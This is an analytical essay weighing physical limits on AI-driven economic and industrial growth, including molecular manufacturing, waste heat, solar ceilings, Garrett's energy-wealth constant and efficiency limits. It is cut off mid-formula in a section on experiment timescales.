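At 300 kelvins, thermal motion typically displaces the tip of an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre by 0.02 nanometres, much less than the distance of about 0.15 nanometres between bonded carbon atoms. The tip would stray by 0.12 nanometres about twice in a billion operations. An arm a hundred times softer would typically stray by 0.2 nanometres and often hit the wrong atom. This is why Drexler's arms are short and thick and made of diamond-like material. His simplest assembler has about 20 million atoms and, as Freitas and Merkle report, tolerates one error in 100 million operations. At that error rate, with one operation per atom, about four in five copies would have no errors.

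Experiments support part of Drexler's case. In 1990, researchers at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on nickel cooled to 4 kelvins, but xenon hardly bonds to anything. In 2003, a Japanese group broke and formed strong bonds by mechanical force, using the tip of an atomic force microscope to remove single silicon atoms from a surface at 78 kelvins and put them back. So Smalley was wrong if he meant that positioning can never control a strong chemical bond.

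Such experiments are still a long way from a factory. Rintamaki lists five milestones: placing atoms mechanically, building a three-dimensional structure, making a motor, making an assembler and making an object large enough to see. By his account, researchers had clearly reached only the first by 2024. A 2008 theoretical study had proposed a set of tools for building diamond, but he found no published experiment that followed it up directly. No general-purpose assembler exists today. Microscopes typically take seconds or minutes to move an atom, whereas Drexler's arm would need to place a million every second. A tiny arm, which has yet to be built, might avoid much of this delay because much of it comes from the microscope's size.

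### The view from chemical engineering

Placing atoms would be only one job in a working plant. A tool reactive enough to add carbon to diamond will also react with water, oxygen or almost anything else that touches it. The arms holding these tools must therefore work in a near-perfect vacuum, inside a machine that takes its feedstock from a liquid. The machine has to keep out every unwanted molecule, recharge each tool after use, and remove by-products and heat. A free-living replicator has to carry all this equipment and also convert whatever material it finds into feedstock.

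Cells solve these problems with soft molecules that work in water and recognise their ingredients by shape. If every replicator that makes its own parts from crude ingredients has to use similar methods, such replicators will look much like bacteria and may grow no faster.

This objection is strong against grey goo but weaker against a factory, because other plants can purify a factory's feedstock, and the factory can consist of many specialised machines, none of which can copy itself. Drexler's design also purifies the feedstock with molecular sorters at the entrance. The sorters, pumps and purification plants still add to the mass that the system must reproduce, and nobody has shown how heavy they would be.

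Early versions could also use far more energy than Drexler estimated. Freitas and Merkle calculate that an assembler they designed with first-generation methods would need 4 to 15 gigajoules per kilogram of copies, about 40 to 150 times Drexler's figure. Binder's solar film, if made by such machines, would take four to fourteen months to generate the energy used to make it, which is not much better than today's panels. Molecular manufacturing would speed up growth only after it became much more efficient.

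In slides for a US Department of Energy workshop, Drexler (2015) also suggested an easier route. Feedstock would diffuse to the work site and bind there by itself, while the machine controlled only which sites were active. This answers some of the practical objections, but it brings back the diffusion limits that enzymes and ribosomes face.

### Days or weeks?

Forecasters of an industrial explosion disagree about how much molecular manufacturing could speed up growth. Davidson and Hadshar expect doubling times of days or weeks in their third stage, nanotechnology, based mainly on a comparison with fruit flies and rats. They also extrapolated the rate at which manufacturing gets cheaper with experience. Forethought reports that, on this extrapolation, doubling times would fall below a day before robots filled the Earth.

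The extrapolation runs into the heat limit. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, getting below a day takes about 26 doublings, a roughly 50-million-fold increase. Starting from a million tonnes of robots, doubling the resulting stock in a day at 100 megajoules per kilogram would release about 200 times as much heat as the Earth receives from the Sun in that time. The extrapolation could hold only if the robots became far lighter or far more efficient.

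Binder left molecular manufacturing out of his solar design, but he argues that using it would not remove the design's main constraints, because the batteries and power lines would have the same physical limits. An economy that stores power overnight and sends it across a country would therefore still take weeks to double, however small its machines are. A material that conducted much better than aluminium for its weight would weaken this argument.

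If everything happens next to the panels, their thickness becomes the main constraint, and Binder says energy requirements alone cannot then rule out doubling in several days. Without storage or transmission, his film would take 0.4 days to generate the energy used to make it, if every material required only its thermodynamic minimum. Processing time and the wait for sunrise would raise the doubling time to about 22 hours, not counting any factories.

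If Drexler's factory ran on sunlight collected by Binder's film, the speed of its assemblers would hardly affect the growth rate. At 100 megajoules per kilogram of product, a square metre of film delivering 40 watts can power the production of 1.4 grams an hour. A factory that makes its own mass in an hour would need to weigh only 1.4 grams to use all that power, while the film weighs 100 grams. Together they would double in 49 hours. The doubling time would be 55 hours if the factory took ten hours to make its own mass, and 48 hours if it took 100 seconds.

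Thinner collectors matter much more. A film a tenth as heavy would collect as much energy as it took to make in about seven hours of average sunlight. Freitas calculated that airborne replicators a micrometre across, using only air and sunlight, could copy themselves in about 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours. They would slow down once they began to shade one another.

Staying close to the panels may also be less restrictive than it sounds. Carrying a kilogram of goods 1,000 kilometres by rail takes about 0.3 megajoules, compared with the 100 megajoules used to make it. An economy could do its energy-intensive work beside the panels and ship finished goods instead of transmitting electricity, though its factories would stand idle at night and every journey would add to the lag.

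## Heat, sunlight and the final size of the economy

Waste heat would limit Freitas's replicators within a month of their release, and it would eventually limit an industry growing at an ordinary pace too. Murphy's argument, the best-known physical argument against lasting growth, assumes that energy use grows by 2.3 per cent a year.

At that rate, today's 18 terawatts would become roughly 100 terawatts by 2100 and 1,000 by 2200. Solar panels on all the Earth's land could deliver about 6,000 terawatts, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, and energy use would reach that level in about 250 years. The estimate is generous because it assumes 40 watts per square metre, the output of Binder's film at a sunny site, across all 149 million square kilometres of land, including Antarctica and leaving no room for farms. Energy use would match the Sun's output after 1,300 years. Murphy adds that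 it would exceed the output of all the stars in the Milky Way 1,100 years later, although light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

### The radiation balance

Fission or fusion could supply energy without using up land. But nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth has to radiate away. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, write the balance, including the greenhouse effect that Freitas left out, as

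S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

S is the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre, and A is the fraction that the planet reflects, about 0.3. The 4 is there because a sphere has four times the area of the disc of sunlight it intercepts. Q is the waste heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, T is the surface temperature and τ allows for the greenhouse effect. If T₀ is the temperature without waste heat, then

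T = T₀(1 + 4Q/(S(1 − A)))^(1/4)

The Earth's absolute temperature rises as the fourth root of the total power it has to radiate. Doubling that power, including the part that comes from sunlight, would raise the temperature by 19 per cent.

The Earth absorbs 238 watts of sunlight per square metre. Human energy use of 18 terawatts, spread over the Earth's surface, adds 0.035 watts per square metre, which warms the planet by about a hundredth of a degree. The greenhouse gases that people have added to the atmosphere contribute 2.7 watts per square metre, over 70 times as much.

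After a thousandfold increase, which takes 300 years at 2.3 per cent a year, Q would be 35. If T₀ is 288 kelvins, T would be 288 × (273/238)^(1/4), or 298 kelvins, a warming of 10 degrees. If growth continued for another century, the average temperature would be close to 90 °C. Murphy, who treats the greenhouse effect a little differently, finds that the surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years.

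Formulas this simple leave out clouds, ice and winds, but they agree reasonably well with a climate model. Balbi and Lingam tested theirs on a 2009 simulation in which the continental United States and western Europe released 1.2 watts of heat per square metre in 2100. The simulation gave warming of 0.44 to 0.54 degrees in those regions. The formula gives 0.36 degrees, so if anything it seems to underestimate the warming.

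In 1969, before most of the debate about limits to growth, the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko wrote that heat from human energy use would become comparable to heat from sunlight in less than two hundred years. That requires energy use to grow by about 5 per cent a year. Growth has slowed since then, which has roughly doubled the time left.

The acceptable amount of warming depends on what has to survive. Balbi and Lingam use two thresholds. The lower one is 6 degrees, at which an ecological model predicted that biodiversity would collapse worldwide if the warming came quickly. The upper one is 42 degrees, at which a planet like the Earth could start losing its oceans to space. Earlier work gave a threshold of 12 degrees, beyond which heat stress would make large areas uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals.

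### Why solar panels add less heat

A nuclear reactor releases energy as heat that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei, whereas a solar panel uses sunlight that was arriving anyway, most of which would have become heat when it hit the ground. Panels on the ground warm the planet mainly because they are darker than the surface they cover.

For perfect panels, Balbi and Lingam give the added heat per joule of useful energy as

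(A − A_s)/(1 − A_s)

where A_s is the fraction of sunlight that the panels reflect. If they reflect none, the added heat is 0.3 joules for every joule delivered. The paper calls this a lower bound, because real panels convert only part of the light they absorb.

A solar panel can add much less heat than a nuclear plant for each joule of electricity it delivers. If a panel receives 200 watts per square metre, delivers 40 and absorbs 15 percentage points more of the light than the ground did, it adds 30 watts of heat per square metre, or 0.75 joules for every joule delivered. On bright desert sand the gap in absorption might be 30 percentage points, which would double the added heat to 1.5 joules. On dark ground the panel might add almost nothing. A nuclear plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity adds 3 joules for every joule delivered, counting the electricity, which also ends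 up as heat.

At 0.75 joules per joule, 6 petawatts of solar electricity would warm the Earth by a little under 3 degrees, compared with 10 degrees for the same amount of nuclear electricity. Solar power is therefore better for a large economy on Earth, although covering all the land with solar panels would do serious damage even without any warming.

People could also block some sunlight with reflective particles in the atmosphere or shades in space. Offsetting 35 watts per square metre of waste heat would require blocking about 15 per cent of the sunlight the Earth now absorbs. This would reduce the output of solar panels but not of nuclear plants.

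### How many doublings are left

These limits are all ceilings, so they determine only how many doublings are left. The table's three rows on warming assume that the energy comes from fission or fusion, and they count all the heat released.

| Ceiling | Power | Doublings from 18 TW | At 2.3% a year | One doubling a year | One doubling a fortnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on all land | 6 PW | 8.4 | 250 years | 8 years | 4 months |
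| 6 degrees of warming | 10 PW | 9.2 | 280 years | 9 years | 4 months |
| 12 degrees of warming | 22 PW | 10.2 | 310 years | 10 years | 5 months |
| 42 degrees of warming | 88 PW | 12.3 | 370 years | 12 years | 6 months |
| All sunlight striking the Earth | 170 PW | 13.2 | 400 years | 13 years | 6 months |
| Entire output of the Sun | 380 trillion TW | 44 | 1,300 years | 44 years | 20 months |

An economy whose energy use doubled every fortnight would cover all the land with solar panels within months.

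Better efficiency changes these dates very little. Cutting waste heat per unit of output by 90 per cent would allow 3.3 more doublings of output. That would delay the limit by a century if output grew 2.3 per cent a year, but by only about six and a half weeks if output doubled every fortnight.

Growth would probably slow down before it reached a ceiling, since the best sites would be used first. In the logistic equation, a simple model of growth towards a ceiling, an economy that starts with a doubling time of one year and has a ceiling of 6 petawatts reaches half of that ceiling in 8.4 years and 99 per cent in 15, so the slowdown adds only several years.

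Materials could also run short earlier. At 1 petawatt, Binder's solar power system would need 12 million tonnes of tin, twice the known reserves. Based on the figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, known copper resources would run out at 1.7 petawatts, with panels covering less than a third of the land. The system needs about 880 million tonnes of copper per petawatt, and known resources, including deposits not yet worth mining, are 1,500 million tonnes. The paper nevertheless claims that copper would become a constraint only once panels covered most of the land. Known nickel resources would run out even sooner, at about 1.4 petawatts. These shortages would limit growth to a little over six doublings from today instead of 8.4, unless the builders found more ore or switched to other materials, such as aluminium for the cables.

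Fast growth also makes it easier to overshoot a safe level of energy use. The radiation balance gives the temperature the Earth eventually reaches, but the oceans take years to warm. If the top 70 metres of the sea had to warm along with the air, 35 watts per square metre would raise the temperature by about 5 degrees in the first year. An economy that doubled every fortnight would multiply its energy use 16-fold in eight weeks, so it could far exceed the safe level before thermometers showed much warming. Murphy notes that *The Limits to Growth* emphasised this kind of delay, which let its simulated economies overshoot and collapse.

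### From energy to the economy

Murphy does not expect waste heat to become a practical problem. He thinks energy use will more likely peak within decades, as fossil fuels decline. The heat calculation neither supports nor contradicts this view, which is a judgement about fuels and their replacements.

Murphy also argues that economic growth must end soon after energy growth does. Suppose physical goods make up half the economy when their production stops growing, and total output continues to grow tenfold per century. Physical goods would be 5 per cent of the economy after 100 years and 0.5 per cent after 200. Food and energy would be almost free relative to incomes. Murphy finds this absurd, because everyone needs food and energy and their supply is fixed, so one rich person could buy all of it and raise the price. He concludes that the share of spending that goes to them must settle at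 some minimum, and that growth in the rest of the economy must then stop.

A limit on the output of food, energy and materials would not by itself stop economic growth. If these sectors kept half of all spending but never grew, and everything else improved by 2 per cent a year, measured output would still grow by about 1 per cent a year. Growth would stop only if the other half also stopped improving. That could happen, because services also use buildings, equipment and power, and efficiency has its own limits, but showing that it would happen requires a separate argument.

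### Karnofsky's galaxy

Physical limits also suggest that the present rate of economic growth is temporary. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky applies the same reasoning to economic output instead of energy. Output that grows by 2 per cent a year doubles every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times as large as today. The Milky Way contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

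Karnofsky, whose project on the subject later grew into Binder's series, concludes that growth of a few per cent a year is temporary. Such growth has lasted a couple of centuries and cannot last another 8,200 years. It could end in stagnation, collapse or an explosion, in which output would double every year or faster until it reached the limits. Using the same count of atoms, Karnofsky calculates that yearly doubling could last at most about 250 years and monthly doubling at most 20 years.

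This limit is less firm than the one on heat. Physical laws link energy use to temperature, but none sets a maximum on how much an arrangement of atoms can be worth. Karnofsky, in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, responds to readers who think that creativity could keep improving life without using more material. Their objection has some force over decades but is much harder to believe over 8,200 years. Even *This Can Go On*, a reply to the original essay, accepts that 2 per cent growth for that long seems unfeasibly high.

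The ceiling does not determine which of the three endings will happen, since stagnation next century and an explosion next decade both fit within it. Karnofsky leans towards an explosion because growth has sped up over thousands of years. One curve that the researcher David Roodman fitted to the historical record reaches infinity this century, which Karnofsky takes to mean that growth will be as fast as possible until it reaches the limits. The case for acceleration thus rests on the curve and on what AI might do, while physics only limits how high the curve can go.

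### How much acceleration do the limits forbid?

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) complain that people who appeal to physical limits rarely say how much acceleration those limits forbid. They ask whether AI could make world output grow by more than 30 per cent a year, roughly ten times the usual rate in rich countries. Growth of 30 per cent a year corresponds to a λ of 0.26 and a doubling time of 2.6 years, and is much slower than most of the growth rates Binder calculates.

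They estimate that energy use could rise about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight available, and that built-up land could expand nearly a hundredfold. Output could therefore grow about a hundredfold even if it needed energy and land in fixed proportion. At 30 per cent a year, that would take 17.5 years. Their figure for present energy use, 40 terawatts, is about twice the usual one, so energy use could rise further than they estimate.

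Computing has even more room to grow. Erdil and Besiroglu think physics would allow 10⁴⁰ operations a year on Earth, enough to run 10¹⁷ virtual workers, or more than ten million for every person alive. If each worker also needed as much energy as a person uses now, the number would be far smaller, but still thousands of times the present population. They judge it "very unlikely" that fundamental physical limits would block explosive growth this century.

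This is a convincing reply to Murphy's kind of argument, but an incomplete reply to arguments from physical limits in general, because nearly all of it concerns how far the economy is from those limits. An economy far below its maximum size can still grow slowly. To rule out a low limit on the growth rate, one has to show how fast capital can reproduce itself. On that point, Erdil and Besiroglu rely mostly on China, whose economy sustained growth of around 10 per cent a year and briefly reached 15 per cent. They argue that AI would only have to double the higher figure.

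Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* has since supplied many of the missing numbers. Its rates for present production methods, 0.79 with today's energy sources and 0.45 with solar power, both exceed 0.26. Even an economy that relied on today's solar panels could therefore pass the 30 per cent mark if machines did all the work and owners reinvested enough. Allowing for construction delays and consumption lowers the rate with today's energy sources to 0.32, which is only slightly above 0.26.

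The numbers support Erdil and Besiroglu's position at the threshold they chose. They give much less support to the idea that the whole economy will double in weeks, because Binder's estimate on that timescale covers only the energy supply.

### Dismantling Mercury

Industry in space could use far more sunlight and radiate its waste heat without warming the Earth. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's 2013 paper *Eternity in six hours* describes how a civilization might collect most of the Sun's output. Machines would take Mercury apart and turn the material into solar collectors orbiting the Sun, and the collectors would power more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that this would take about three decades, assuming that mined material took five years to become a working collector.

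Their model calculates how long a collector takes to generate the energy used to produce it, and a simplified version shows what sets the pace. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes 9 megajoules. Suppose a square metre of collector weighs 4 kilograms and half the rock is usable, so each square metre requires 8 kilograms of rock and 72 megajoules of lifting. If a tenth of the energy goes into lifting and the rest into refining, manufacturing and losses, the total is 720 megajoules. Sunlight at Mercury's distance averages 9,100 watts per square metre, so a collector that converts a third of it generates the 720 megajoules per square metre in 2.8 days.

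With no delays, the collectors would double every 1.9 days. Starting from one square kilometre, they would need 55 doublings to surround the Sun, which would take three and a half months. A lag slows the growth rate to λ = a exp(−λτ), where a is the rate without delays and τ is the lag. With a five-year lag, the doubling time is eight and a half months, and the same 55 doublings take 39 years. Collectors ten times as heavy would lengthen the total to about 60 years, while cutting the lag to one year would shorten it to about 10.

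Beyond the Sun, the speed of light limits growth. A civilization that spreads in all directions at that speed reaches a volume proportional to the cube of the time t since it set out, so the number of stars within reach grows at a relative rate of 3/t. That is 3 per cent a year after a century and 0.3 per cent a year after a millennium. There are about four stars per thousand cubic light years near the Sun. Even if each shone as brightly as the Sun, energy use that doubled every year from today would exceed the output of all the stars within reach after about 55 years, well short of the 250-year limit obtained by counting atoms.

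## Whether past energy use shows that growth must stay slow

Energy use could double many more times before reaching physical limits such as waste heat, yet the world economy has never doubled in less than about 13 years. Some sceptics think this record is better evidence about future growth than any calculation of what physics allows.

The record of past growth counts against an industrial explosion. In *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, Magnus Vinding points out that world output grew by more than 5 per cent a year in the 1960s but by only about 3 per cent in the 2010s. Output has doubled roughly three times since 1960, and he finds no earlier run of three doublings that ended with slower growth than it began with. Growth in energy use has slowed as well. Over the same decades, computers took over most of the world's calculation and robots a growing share of factory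 work. If replacing people with machines made growth explode, some acceleration should have appeared by now.

Slower population growth explains part of the slowdown, as one of Vinding's readers pointed out. Past slow growth also does not show that growth must stay slow unless there is a reason for the pattern to continue. In *Long-run global economic growth*, the atmospheric scientist Timothy Garrett (2014) offers a reason based on thermodynamics.

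### Garrett's constant

Garrett treats civilization as an open system, which stays away from equilibrium only because energy keeps flowing through it. Roads crack, machines rust and people forget things, so civilization needs energy just to stay the same size. A larger civilization needs more, so Garrett expects the world's energy use to be proportional to its wealth.

His measure of wealth is unusual. He adds up all the economic output there has ever been, corrected for inflation. If Y is world output per year, W is this accumulated total and E is the rate of energy use, then

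W = ∫Y dt and E = αW

where α is a constant. (Garrett writes it as λ.)

In *Past world economic production constrains current energy demands*, Garrett, Grasselli and Keen (2020) estimate α at 5.9 ± 0.1 gigawatts per trillion dollars at 2010 prices. By 2017 the world had produced about $3,400 trillion of output, which gives 20 terawatts, roughly what the world was using. At that ratio, every $170 of output permanently adds a watt to the world's energy use.

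The energy figures cover 1980 to 2017. For output, Garrett and colleagues used official statistics back to 1970 and historical estimates back to the year 1. Nobody knows how much the world produced before that, so they assumed that W was then growing as fast as the population, by 0.059 per cent a year. Yearly output was about 0.147 trillion dollars, which makes W 0.147/0.00059, or about 250 trillion dollars. This assumption has a limited effect on α, since more than half of all output dates from after 1980. Doubling the starting value of W lowers α to 5.2, and halving it raises α to 6.2.

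Energy use and W both more than doubled during the 38 years, while α averaged 6.04 in the 1980s and 5.79 after 2010. *Lotka's wheel and the long arm of history* (Garrett, 2022) extends the comparison to 50 years. *Long-run evolution of the global economy* (Garrett, 2016) provides a test of sorts. It starts the model with data from the 1950s and calculates how fast output and energy use would grow between 2000 and 2010. The model's skill score was above 90 per cent, which on the usual definition means its error was less than a tenth of that from assuming simple persistence.

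### What the constant implies for growth

If α is constant, energy use must grow at the same rate as W:

growth rate of E = Y/W = α(Y/E)

In 2017, output was about 80 trillion dollars, so this rate was 80/3,400, or 2.4 per cent a year. Output grows at this rate plus the rate at which output per unit of energy improves.

Garrett draws two conclusions from this equation. Greater efficiency speeds up energy use, because Y/E appears on the right-hand side. Growth also has a lot of inertia, because W contains more than 40 years' worth of output at the 2017 rate, so a few unusual years hardly change it. Garrett and colleagues calculate that holding carbon dioxide emissions steady while energy use grows by 2.4 per cent a year would take more than a gigawatt of new nuclear or renewable power every day.

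The equation does not set a maximum for Y/W. Suppose output had doubled every year for five years from 2017. Y/W would have reached 37 per cent a year. W would have roughly doubled, so the constant implies that energy use would also have only doubled, while yearly output rose 32-fold. No steel industry could increase output that much with only twice the energy, since the best plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum. The constant therefore underestimates the energy needed for very fast growth, so it cannot be used to argue that energy would hold growth back.

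The thermodynamic part of the model is even more permissive. Garrett and colleagues assume that civilization would dissipate its stored potential energy in a time τ if the supply stopped, and that it grows on whatever share ε of its energy is left after upkeep. For small ε,

λ ≈ ε/τ

They take τ to be about a day, roughly how often people commute. Growth of 2 per cent a year then requires a surplus of less than 0.01 per cent. A surplus of 1 per cent would make λ 0.01 per day, and civilization would double in ten weeks. I doubt anyone would defend that figure, but nothing in the model rules it out.

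### Criticism and replies

In *A thermodynamic power theory of value*, Garrett says that some of the published criticism confuses W with physical capital or with gross domestic product (GDP), which is output in a single year. In *GDP is not Wealth* he adds that falling energy use per dollar of GDP is not evidence against his constant. He is right, because energy per dollar of GDP fell much faster than energy per dollar of W from 1980 to 2017, when GDP grew by 2.8 per cent a year, W by 2.1 per cent and energy use by 1.8 per cent. In *Frequently asked questions (and criticisms)*, he responds to concerns about the poor quality of GDP statistics by saying that errors tend to cancel when one adds up many years.

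Hanley recently objected that α cannot be constant because it averages the efficiency of every firm in the world, though he thought the rest of the model could work without it. Nolthenius checked the data independently in *A response to the Hanley submission critique* and found that the ratio has been essentially constant since 1970.

The ratio has clearly been roughly constant, but this is limited evidence, because both series rise smoothly by about 2 per cent a year, and any two such series will keep a nearly constant ratio for decades. Thirty-eight yearly figures of this kind therefore amount to far fewer than 38 independent tests.

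The fit has also got worse. Between 2010 and 2017 energy use grew by 1.6 per cent a year, whereas the constant implied 2.4 per cent. Garrett and colleagues suggest that the statistics may have underestimated inflation, but add that a sustained fall in α would be evidence that the economy was separating from its energy needs. If output has grown by about 3 per cent a year since 2017, the constant still implies that energy use should grow by 2.4 per cent a year. It grew by 1.7 per cent in 2025, again below the implied rate, though one year is weak evidence.

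A deeper problem is that W includes restaurant meals eaten decades ago and buildings that fell down long before anyone now alive was born. Taken literally, E = αW means that a world with constant energy use would produce nothing, since any output would increase W. Garrett and colleagues recognize this difficulty and compare past output to a tree's leaves, which die every autumn but have helped the trunk to grow. They also show that W would be proportional to physical capital if people always used the same fraction of output for consumption and repairs.

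This condition would fail if machines replaced human labour and their owners reinvested most of the proceeds. Suppose that a twentieth of output now goes into enlarging the capital stock, after consumption and repairs, and that energy use is proportional to capital. An automated economy that put half its output into new capital would add a watt of energy use for every $17 it produced, instead of every $170, so its energy use would grow much faster than the constant implies. Garrett's relation describes an economy that consumes most of its output, and it does not limit the speed, size or efficiency of an economy that consumes a smaller share.

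### The entropy argument against AI-driven growth

An August 2025 essay on the Technosphere blog applies thermodynamics directly to AI. A reader's comment names the author as Carsten Herrmann-Pillath of the Max Weber Centre in Erfurt. This is very probably right, since *A Unified Evolutionary Approach to the Biosphere and the Technosphere?* describes him as the blog's manager and a lead contributor.

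Herrmann-Pillath (2025), in *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth*, starts from the physicist Rolf Landauer's result that erasing one bit of information releases at least k_BT ln 2 of heat, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvins. Real computers release far more. AI might design more efficient ones, but people would respond by computing more, so energy use and entropy production would still rise. Faster growth would also lead people to replace their phones and other goods more often, which would use up more materials. Herrmann-Pillath concludes that explosive growth in AI cannot cause explosive growth in the economy.

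The argument mixes several kinds of claim.

| Premise | Kind of claim | How well it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing information releases a minimum of heat | Physics | Well established |
| Real computers cannot reach this minimum | Physics | True of any computer working at a useful speed |
| Language models produce unusually large amounts of entropy | Engineering | Herrmann-Pillath calls it a hunch |
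| No AI could compute the most efficient design | Mathematics | Unproven, and a better design need not be the best one |
| People spend efficiency gains on more use | Economics | Often true, but the size of the effect varies |
| Faster growth uses more materials | Economics | Likely if the growth is physical |

Physics can set the energy needed for a calculation, but the effect on growth depends on how much energy is available. By Binder's figures, a server with eight AI chips could do the work of about 130 people. The server draws around 14 kilowatts, or 110 watts per worker replaced, while world energy use averages more than two kilowatts per person. If matching a human brain took 100 times as much computing, which is within the plausible range, replacing each worker would take 11 kilowatts and the essay's worry would be serious. In the discussion of *AI industrial takeoff*, Binder accepts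 that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth substantially, though he expects costs to keep falling.

The premise about extra use, which economists call the rebound effect, counts against the conclusion. If chips become ten times as efficient and energy use for computing still triples, people are running 30 times as many calculations. An economy in which every saving leads to more production is growing. The rebound effect makes it likely that fast growth would use a great deal of energy, but it is a reason to expect slow growth only if energy supply cannot keep up. The essay does not estimate how fast that supply could grow.

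There is also no shortage of places to put the entropy, since waste heat from human energy use is still a tiny fraction of the heat the Earth radiates into space. A reader of the essay extends the idea to radioactive waste, ruined landscapes and lost species. These are real harms from growth, and some of them may be good reasons to slow it down, but thermodynamic entropy does not measure them.

The remaining argument is that entropy production can only grow so large. If it kept rising, it would eventually reach the limit Murphy calculated for waste heat, whether people or machines did the work.

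### Motors, pumps and heat pumps

Vinding's argument that some technologies have little room left to improve does not depend on a theory of civilization. He quotes Murphy's observation that electric motors, pumps, battery charging and power lines "operate at near perfect efficiency (often around 90%)". A motor that is 90 per cent efficient can improve by a factor of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Solar cells have become more than 40 times as efficient since the late 1800s, but their efficiency can at most roughly double from here. Signals already cross the world at close to the speed of light.

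Vinding thinks that many of the gains behind twentieth-century growth were of this kind and cannot be repeated. Industry would then have to grow mostly by building more of the same equipment. He expects that to cost more than people are used to, because efficiency gains have helped pay for past expansion. He does not claim that any of his arguments is strong by itself.

One reader called the examples "seriously cherry picked" and offered some others. A heat pump uses work to move heat from a cold place to a warm one. The most heat it can deliver per unit of work is

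T_h/(T_h − T_c)

For a room at 20 °C (293 kelvins) when it is 10 °C outside, this is 293/10, or about 29, while real heat pumps deliver about four. The reader also estimated that a typical field turns about 0.1 per cent of its sunlight into food, and that crushing rock is only about 1 per cent efficient. The efficiency of rock crushing matters for growth because crushing and grinding take about 12 megajoules for each kilogram of copper, and would take 1.2 megajoules at 10 per cent efficiency.

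The heat pump has less room for improvement than the formula suggests, because the limit of 29, like the Carnot efficiency, can be reached only at zero power. If heat needs a 10-degree temperature difference to enter the working fluid outdoors and another 10 degrees to leave it indoors, the fluid must span 30 degrees instead of 10, and the limit drops to 303/30, or about 10.

Vinding replied that he never meant his examples to represent all technologies. Another reader objected, more convincingly I think, that listing technologies with little room left to improve cannot show that few technologies have plenty. Any such list also leaves out technologies that have yet to be invented.

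Efficiency is only part of what limits growth. Raising a motor's efficiency from 90 to 100 per cent would increase its power density p by 11 per cent, but making the motor with half as much metal would double p without changing the efficiency. Binder's solar film is only slightly more efficient than ordinary panels, and its short payback time comes mainly from its light weight. The 90 per cent figures are correct as ceilings on efficiency, but they do not limit how fast anyone can build motors.

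### Room left in computing

Computing is the clearest example of a technology far from its limits. The reader who brought up heat pumps estimated that ordinary computing could become about five orders of magnitude more efficient. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle improve efficiency by many more orders of magnitude.

The first figure can be checked against Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. It carries out about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second on 700 watts, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. If each operation erases about a thousand bits, which is a rough guess, Landauer's minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per operation, and the chip uses about 240,000 times that. A fast computer could not reach the minimum, for the same reason that a heat pump cannot reach its theoretical limit of 29, but coming within a factor of 100 of it would still improve efficiency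 more than 2,000-fold.

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a self-described rough research note, considers what happens once AI systems can design and build better AI systems. Herrmann-Pillath compares the hope that a feedback loop of this kind could escape its need for energy to a perpetual motion machine. A loop that stops at a physical limit violates no physical law, so the comparison would be fair only if anyone expected the loop to run forever. How quickly it would run depends on how fast people or machines can find the improvements.

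More efficient chips would do little directly to speed the growth of heavy industry, because data centres take only about half a per cent of output in Binder's fastest-growing mix. They matter more if human-level AI needs far more computing than he assumes.

### Why past automation may be a poor guide

Vinding relies more on the historical record than on efficiency. Machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries without causing an explosion in growth, and he asks why the remaining tasks should be different.

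One possible answer is that the last tasks to be automated matter most. Suppose making anything takes ten different tasks in equal amounts, with a tenth of the workforce on each, and that there are plenty of machines for every task they can do. When machines take over five tasks, the displaced workers move to the other five and output doubles. When machines have taken over nine, output is ten times its starting level. If machines took over half of the remaining human tasks every 30 years, output would double every 30 years, which looks like ordinary growth of 2.3 per cent a year. The number of workers would limit output until machines took over the tenth task, and would no longer limit it after that.

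Vinding cites a model of this sort by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues and agrees that it describes recent growth reasonably well. He doubts the last step because he expects energy, mines and factories to limit growth once labour no longer does. This is a fair objection to the ten-task example, which assumes plentiful machines. It is a weaker objection to Binder's calculation of growth with labour automated, which includes the equipment every industry needs and still gives a doubling time of under a year before accounting for delays and consumption.

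Vinding and one of his readers also disagreed about robots. Vinding puts growth in the number of robots at about 12 per cent a year. He argued that if future robots keep to that rate, an economy that depended on them would grow no faster than that unless each robot also became more productive. The reader answered that today's industrial robots do narrow jobs, so their sales are a poor guide to demand for a robot that could do almost any job. Vinding expects robots to acquire those abilities one at a time and factories to buy more of them gradually as they do, with no sudden jump in demand. The reader thinks a new kind of robot could improve quickly, overtake the old kind and then sell much faster than the old kind ever did. Energy statistics from the past century cannot be used to tell which of them is right, because general-purpose robots were not on sale for most of that period.

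## How long experiments take, and how fast technology improves

How quickly a new kind of robot could improve depends partly on how long each version takes to test. The same is true of Binder's solar film, which nobody has yet left in the sun for a year. A growth calculation starts from machines with known performance, but someone has to measure the performance of new designs, and some of the tests are hard to speed up.

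### Tests that take a fixed time

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei lists the speed of the outside world first among the things that would limit even a very intelligent AI. Amodei is a biophysicist by training and runs the AI company Anthropic. He writes that growing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments can take months, and human trials often take years, or decades if the question is about long-term effects.

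Crystals also take time to grow. To make silicon for chips, manufacturers slowly pull a single crystal out of a pool of molten silicon. The silicon gives off heat as it solidifies, and this heat has to escape through the crystal, so the crystal can grow no faster than

v = kG/(ρL)

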